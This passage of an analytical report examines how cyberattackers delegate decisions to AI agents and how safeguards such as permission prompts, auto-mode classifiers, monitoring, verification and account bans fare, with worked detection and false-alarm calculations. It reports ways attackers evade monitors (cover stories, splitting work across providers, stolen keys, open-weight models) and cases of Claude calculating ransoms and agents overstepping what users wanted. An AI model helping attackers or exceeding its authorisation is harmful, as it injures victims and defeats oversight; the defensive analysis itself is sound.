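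Attackers handed over decisions about purpose last in every case, but this finding is weaker than it looks because it is partly true by definition. An operation in which no human wanted an attack, like the one against Hugging Face, doesn't count as delegation, so a human must make at least one decision about purpose. Investigators may also assume that a person set the goal when they have no record of who did. Only later decisions about purpose, such as what to do when the expected data is missing or how much money is enough, can test the prediction that purpose comes last. GTG-2002 is the best-documented case of such decisions, and the agent had a large part in them.

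The cases don't settle whether attackers first hand over the choice of target or the commitment to break in. GTG-50020 chose his victims and let agents break in unsupervised, and exploit_agent's owners apparently chose a kind of victim and did the same. GTG-10007 points the other way, because its agents widened the list of organisations to scan while humans took part in intrusions. The comparison also depends on how an analyst grades a standing order to break in wherever possible. It gets a grade of 1 because the agent decides each case, but a lower grade would be defensible because the attacker has decided in advance that the agent will usually break in.

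### Why attackers might delegate in this order

Saving time is the simplest explanation. In the worked example of 1,000 decisions, 900 were steps and two were about purpose. If a person needed one minute for each step and ten minutes for each question of purpose, delegating the steps would save 15 hours, compared with 20 minutes for delegating purpose. Even an attacker who trusted an agent completely would save little time by letting it choose the goal. The same reasoning explains why an attacker racing to exploit a new flaw, or attacking 30 companies in four days, might also stop approving each break-in.

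The consequences of mistakes explain some delegation decisions that speed does not. GTG-10007 is the most useful case because the same group supervised some kinds of work and not others. Its agents worked unattended when they tested ideas on lab copies or collected public documents, where a mistake had almost no consequences, but humans were present for intrusions, where a mistake could expose the group. The group may also have supervised intrusions because they are harder for agents, but GTG-50014's agents seem to have managed them well enough.

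GTG-20006's operators may have made each targeting decision themselves because spies have more to lose from a mistake than criminals do. But GTG-10007 was also spying, and it let its list of candidates grow automatically, so the difference between spies and criminals is only a tendency.

Attackers' choices about which decisions to hand over seem to depend only partly on what models do well. Malware was the most common use among the 832 accounts, which fits that explanation, since writing code is one of the things models do best. The explanation also implies that attackers keep higher-level decisions because models would handle them badly. But Claude was already setting ransom demands in mid-2025, and later attackers with better models mostly kept decisions about making money for themselves. They may have judged the model's advice poor, but it is at least as likely that they wanted to decide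 how they got paid.

Attackers' lack of skill is a good predictor of which decisions they hand over first. Choosing a route through an unfamiliar network takes expertise that wanting money or disliking a political party doesn't require. An unskilled attacker therefore has to delegate decisions about method and step, but can easily keep those about purpose and target. GTG-50014's operators fit this description, as does the attacker at the water utility, who showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, according to Dragos. They may have had only formal authority over anything they approved.

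Skilled attackers also delegate decisions about methods. GTG-20006 had custom malware and a long list of government targets, and still let agents decide how to rebuild its tools. But attackers differ in how much they delegate, as shown by three operations against organisations in Japan that the security company TrendAI reconstructed from exposed servers. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that one attacker used a platform of 44 agents for everything from finding flaws to writing up the results. In the second operation, a human led and a model helped with planning and tools. In the third, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts. The third case suggests that skilled attackers can manage with less delegation, though one operator is weak evidence.

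Refusals could also lead attackers to delegate decisions in this order, because someone who hides his aim from a commercial model can't easily delegate decisions about purpose to it. But a commercial model calculated GTG-2002's ransoms, which is strong evidence against this as a general explanation. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers away from those models, but the finding doesn't show which decisions attackers would have delegated to them.

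Ordinary Claude Code users also keep most planning decisions and leave most execution decisions to the agent. They delegate in much the same order as attackers without facing refusals or fearing arrest, so those pressures aren't needed to explain the order. The more likely causes are wanting to save time and wanting to set one's own goals, which apply to both groups.

Attackers may also vary around the common pattern as much as the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed. Operators as different as the three TrendAI described could all delegate the steps of an attack before its purpose, but differ in how they delegate nearly all the decisions in between.

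## What delegation means for the safeguards on agents

Before a coding agent does something risky, its harness usually asks the user for permission. This protects users from their agents' mistakes, but it doesn't protect the victim of an attack, because the attacker is the user giving permission.

### Approval by a hostile human

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineer John Hughes lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted. It may also misjudge how much an action will affect, obey hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page (*prompt injection*), or pursue a goal of its own. In all four cases, the user is innocent and would want to stop the action. In one of Hughes's examples, a user asks an agent to tidy up old versions of some code, and the agent also tries to delete the copies on a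 shared server. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, similarly names accidents and prompt injection as the two safety problems to solve in a blog post about auto mode.

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, but the classifier also depends on the user's authorisation. It treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from making decisions that nobody delegated to it, but an attacker can authorise the theft of a database as easily as an honest user can authorise a backup. Users can also edit the classifier's list of trusted systems and the kinds of action it blocks, which makes sense only if they are honest.

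In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude stops and asks the human what to do if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. When a program runs Claude Code unattended, the process ends instead. The rule is therefore stricter for an unattended attack than for a supervised one, though attackers don't have to use auto mode.

Approvals can even help an attacker, because the pause before each break-in gave GTG-1002's operators a chance to catch Claude's mistakes. Victims have to rely on the agent's refusal, the provider's monitoring and their own defences.

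### How refusal, monitoring and defence change

An attacker who delegates more decisions writes fewer prompts, so the model has fewer chances to refuse. An intrusion of 1,000 actions would take 200 prompts at five actions per prompt, roughly the rate in the Mexican case. At 100 actions per prompt, it would take only ten, all of which may sound harmless.

An operator who dictates every command can keep the model from knowing what the commands are for. An agent that chooses its own route has to work out what each machine does and who owns it, and it may discover that its supposed client is a hospital with no relationship to the operator. The agent can refuse only if it recognises what it is doing, so it needs to reconsider the job as evidence comes in, not only when it reads the first prompt. Even an agent that recognises an attack may not refuse to help. Claude calculated ransoms for GTG-2002,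 although the purpose of that task is hard to miss.

Refusal becomes less reliable when a lead agent splits the work. This is because, as Anthropic points out, the second agent treats the lead agent's instruction as a user's, so the job looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks a job when the lead agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before the results go back. A check for misuse would also work well at the handover, because the lead agent's plan reveals more about an operation than any single piece of it.

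Providers can also look for a pattern across many actions. OpenAI (2025) describes its investigations as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Longer chains of actions give a monitor more chances. If it has a probability *q* of noticing each of *k* harmful actions, and the chances are independent, it will notice at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

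With *q* at 5 percent, the monitor has a 5 percent chance of catching a single action, a 64 percent chance of catching at least one of 20, and a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 100. The formula assumes these chances are independent, but in practice a monitor that misses the first action because of a cover story will probably miss the fiftieth for the same reason. Longer chains therefore improve detection less than the formula suggests, and long sessions by honest users also give the monitor more chances to raise false alarms.

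The victim's own defences work regardless of which model the attacker uses or what the attacker has told it. Their main difficulty is responding in time. Anthropic describes one intrusion by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in which a single stolen developer token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, bulk data theft began within hours of the first access. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late in both cases, so defenders may have to let software cut off a suspicious account without waiting for a person to approve it.

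Unattended agents tend to be conspicuous. According to TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026), most AI attacks are still noisy, but some Chinese hackers now run slow ones to avoid detection. A slow attack gives defenders more time but fewer signs to notice, and the attacker gives up some of the speed that made delegation attractive.

### Checks at commitment decisions

A provider can't examine every action with equal care, so it might concentrate on commitment decisions, such as the first use of passwords the agent has found or the export of a large amount of data. These decisions are rare (eight of 1,000 in the worked example), so checking each one slowly and carefully would add little work overall.

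They are also harder to disguise than purpose. A cover story can make a theft sound like a security test, but the data still has to leave the victim's network. If the agent carries out that step, the provider can see it, whether the attacker ordered it or the agent chose it. Attackers could avoid the check by taking these steps themselves, but someone attacking 30 companies in four days has little time to do that.

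In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier makes checks of this kind. By default, it blocks more than 20 kinds of action, including searching a machine for usable passwords, sending internal data outside, mass-deleting cloud storage and installing ways to keep access. For example, if an agent gets a login error and starts looking for other keys to try, the classifier stops it because those keys may belong to a different job.

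The classifier works in two stages. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast first stage flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The second stage, which reasons in writing, rechecks the flagged actions, and it cut false alarms to 0.4 percent. The full system missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for agents going too far could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

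In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A check for misuse could avoid this error by ignoring the user's agreement. Anthropic tested a similar version, which was given only the agent's actions and none of the user's words. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

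That result points to the main objection to commitment checks, which is that honest people take the same steps as attackers. A company that changes its database supplier exports all its data, and an administrator who takes over from a colleague may need to find old passwords. The conversation often lacks the context that separates these cases from theft, such as the fact that a file is the company's only backup.

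Commitment checks also come too late for some kinds of misuse. Most of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned had used AI to develop malware or other capabilities, work an attacker can finish without the agent touching a victim's network. To prevent this, a provider still has to refuse the request for the malware.

Guru and colleagues offer some support for monitoring what agents do inside a network. Accounts that used AI to move between machines averaged 56.4 on a risk scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts in the sample, and no other technique predicted high risk as well. But Anthropic had already banned every account in the sample, so the comparison can't show how often honest users do the same.

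Commitment checks seem worthwhile if a suspicious step triggers a pause rather than an immediate ban. During the pause, the provider could ask for evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the system's owner had agreed to a test. This would delay honest users, but an attacker would have to forge the proof or do the step without the agent.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI began verifying security workers in February. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to attack it. The company trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and runs classifiers that look for suspicious activity. It accepted that these measures might hinder honest security workers while it adjusted them. In April,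 Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as moving from restricting what its models can do to checking who uses them.

By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Access | Intended users | Working demonstration of a published flaw | Test of the flaw on a live system |
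|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Everyone | Flagged, or a safer alternative offered | Not shown |
| Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Provided | Safer alternative offered |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group with stronger verification | Not shown | Program written for the live system and tried on a local test service |

The last two columns show OpenAI's own examples, chosen to illustrate the difference, so they don't show how consistently the models behave. Verified defenders on the middle level still can't get help with stealing passwords, hiding in a network or attacking other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to refuse less often than the ordinary model, but not to be much more capable.

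OpenAI expects to widen access as it becomes more confident about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Attackers mostly choose their targets themselves. A provider that asks which systems a customer is allowed to test, and notices when the agent targets others, can therefore check a decision the human made as well as those left to the agent.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach. Guru and colleagues report that automatic safeguards on its most capable models block requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Work that could serve either attack or defence goes through a Cyber Verification Program for defenders. In June, the company was also developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps on their own, decide to change direction, or use hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol.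 These signals come closest to detecting delegation itself, but Guru and colleagues give no error rates for them.

Google's May report puts more emphasis on accounts. Google disables those it finds to be malicious, and uses its own agents to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. It also shut down the assets behind PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that sent a description of the screen to a Gemini model and carried out the taps and swipes the model chose. Disabling an account works even if every prompt looked innocent, but Google has to discover the misuse first, and by then there may already be victims.

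### The false-alarm problem

Most of the alerts from any of these detectors can be false, even if the detector is fairly accurate, because honest security work is far more common than attacks. Suppose a provider handles one million security sessions, of which 1,000 (0.1 percent) are malicious. If its detector catches 90 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones, it produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alerts are right.

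In general, if a share *p* of sessions is malicious, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest sessions that it flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help:

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 900 | 9,990 | 8 percent |
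| Detector catches every attack | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9 percent |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percent | 900 | 999 | 47 percent |
| Verification removes 90 percent of honest sessions | 900 | 999 | 47 percent |

Catching more attacks barely improves the accuracy of the alerts. Verifying honest users improves it as much as making the detector ten times less prone to false alarms. But the last row assumes that no attacker gets verified. If 200 of the 1,000 malicious sessions came from verified accounts and the detector ignored those accounts, it would miss those 200 sessions, and those attackers would also have a more permissive model.

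Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. Automatic bans would shut out about 11 honest sessions for every malicious one. Human review would be fairer, but at ten minutes each, the 10,890 alerts would take 1,815 hours, about a year's work for one person. Asking users for verification would take less work than human review and do less harm to honest users than automatic bans.

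False alarms also build up over long sessions. Auto mode's false alarm rate is 0.4 percent per action, so if errors were independent, about a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked actions would contain at least one. In auto mode this does little harm, because Claude usually finds another way to do the job. But a misuse detector with the same error rate that suspended an account after one alert would cut off many long, harmless sessions.

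How a provider combines its evidence also affects the number of false alarms. Guru and colleagues score each account by adding up the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible damage. Multiplying the three would give a score of zero to any case with no clear intent. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces code that could spread by itself while experimenting with an agent. Adding catches such cases early, which helps prevention, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of a crime.

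A delegation profile would not solve the problem. A *penetration tester*, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, chooses the goal, gets the list of targets from the client, and may leave nearly all the methods and steps to an agent. That is much the same profile as an attacker like GTG-50020. In terms of odds,

odds of an attack after seeing the profile = odds before × (share of attacks with the profile / share of honest sessions with it)

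Suppose 80 percent of attacks and 40 percent of honest security sessions had a given profile. Seeing that profile would only double the odds of an attack, raising the probability from 0.1 to about 0.2 percent. If the two shares were equal, seeing it would not change the odds at all. Heavy delegation is common among honest users of coding agents, so the true ratio between the shares is unlikely to be large.

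The tools are no better guide, because attackers also use ones made for penetration testing. Google saw a suspected Chinese group use Strix, a set of penetration-testing agents, in a campaign against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, mentions another campaign that used a penetration-testing framework to steal credentials for Amazon's cloud.

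The same person may be both an honest tester and an attacker. One of the criminals that Anthropic investigated claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, his record might help him pass an identity check. Permission to attack a particular system is better evidence of honest testing than a tester's reputation, his tools or how much he delegates.

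### Attacks that providers cannot stop

A provider's safeguards protect only against people whose use of its models it can see. Anyone can download an *open-weight model*, run it without a provider watching, and alter it to refuse less. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders early. The exploit_agent system already ran partly on its owners' machines. Attackers can also download the harness. Anthropic notes that public frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself.

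An attacker who uses stolen access looks like somebody else. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A verified defender's key would be even more useful to an attacker, because it might come with weaker safeguards. Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has therefore required users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts with phishing-resistant logins. This makes it harder to steal a password by trickery, but it doesn't help if an attacker already controls the defender's computer.

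Banned attackers may soon regain access. Google found attackers using intermediaries, automated account registration and free trials to get anonymous access to the best models. PROMPTSPY's operators could replace its Gemini access keys remotely, so they had evidently planned for losing some. Bans still delay attackers, but much less than they would if attackers had to prove their identity to open a new account.

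Attackers can also divide the work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. A provider may then never see a commitment decision. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they know about an attacker, as Anthropic does with industry partners and governments.

The safeguards are still useful despite these limits, because an attacker who has to switch to a weaker model or take the riskiest steps by hand can reach fewer victims. But when an attacker runs his own model, the only obstacles are the model's remaining refusals and the victim's defences, so better monitoring by providers cannot replace faster software updates and tighter control of passwords.

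### Recording who decided

Investigators need common terms to compare the human's role across attacks. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue provides such terms for techniques, but Guru and colleagues pointed out that in June 2026 it had no entry for an AI that ran a chain of attack stages or acted without human intervention. Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE at the time.

The catalogue already covered some uses of AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* describes entries added in version 19 in April, including one for querying public AI services and one for generating content such as scam emails. The first includes asking an AI to identify organisations to attack, but it would apply equally to an attacker who picked from the AI's suggestions and one who attacked whatever the AI named.

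Version 20 of ATT&CK followed on 13 October. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes new techniques that involve AI and a new entry for the AI-assisted breach of the Mexican government. Its section on business networks grew from MITRE's April count of 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques to 227 and 479. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks direct and indirect prompt injection and "Anti-Automation Evasion" as new. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also mentions carrying data out through AI agents. These four entries name things that attackers do to or with AI systems, but none is for an agent that runs an attack, and none records who made a decision.

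MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has included simulated prompt injection against companies' chatbots in its work on ATLAS. The AI is the target in such an attack, so ATLAS is not an obvious place to record how much an attacker delegated to their own agent.

Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories for autonomous behaviour and decision-making that apply across techniques. These would let investigators search for similar cases, but a single label for "AI orchestration" would hide the human's role, as a single level of autonomy does. Giving each important technique in an attack one of the four grades used in a delegation profile would be more useful.

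A practical objection is that ATT&CK is mainly for defenders, whose logs seldom show whether a person or an AI agent made a decision. If ATT&CK required them to record this, many would guess. MITRE's entries for whole campaigns are a better place for this information, because investigators sometimes have the attacker's prompts by the time they write one. Each entry would need to allow "unknown" as an answer and note the evidence behind the answer given, such as a provider's log or data from the attacker's server.

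Incident databases could use the same fields. *The Agent Incident Registry* already grades how much authority an agent exercised, but it would also need to record whether a human knew that the agent would face the decision. Without that information, users of a database could not distinguish a criminal's operation from an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.
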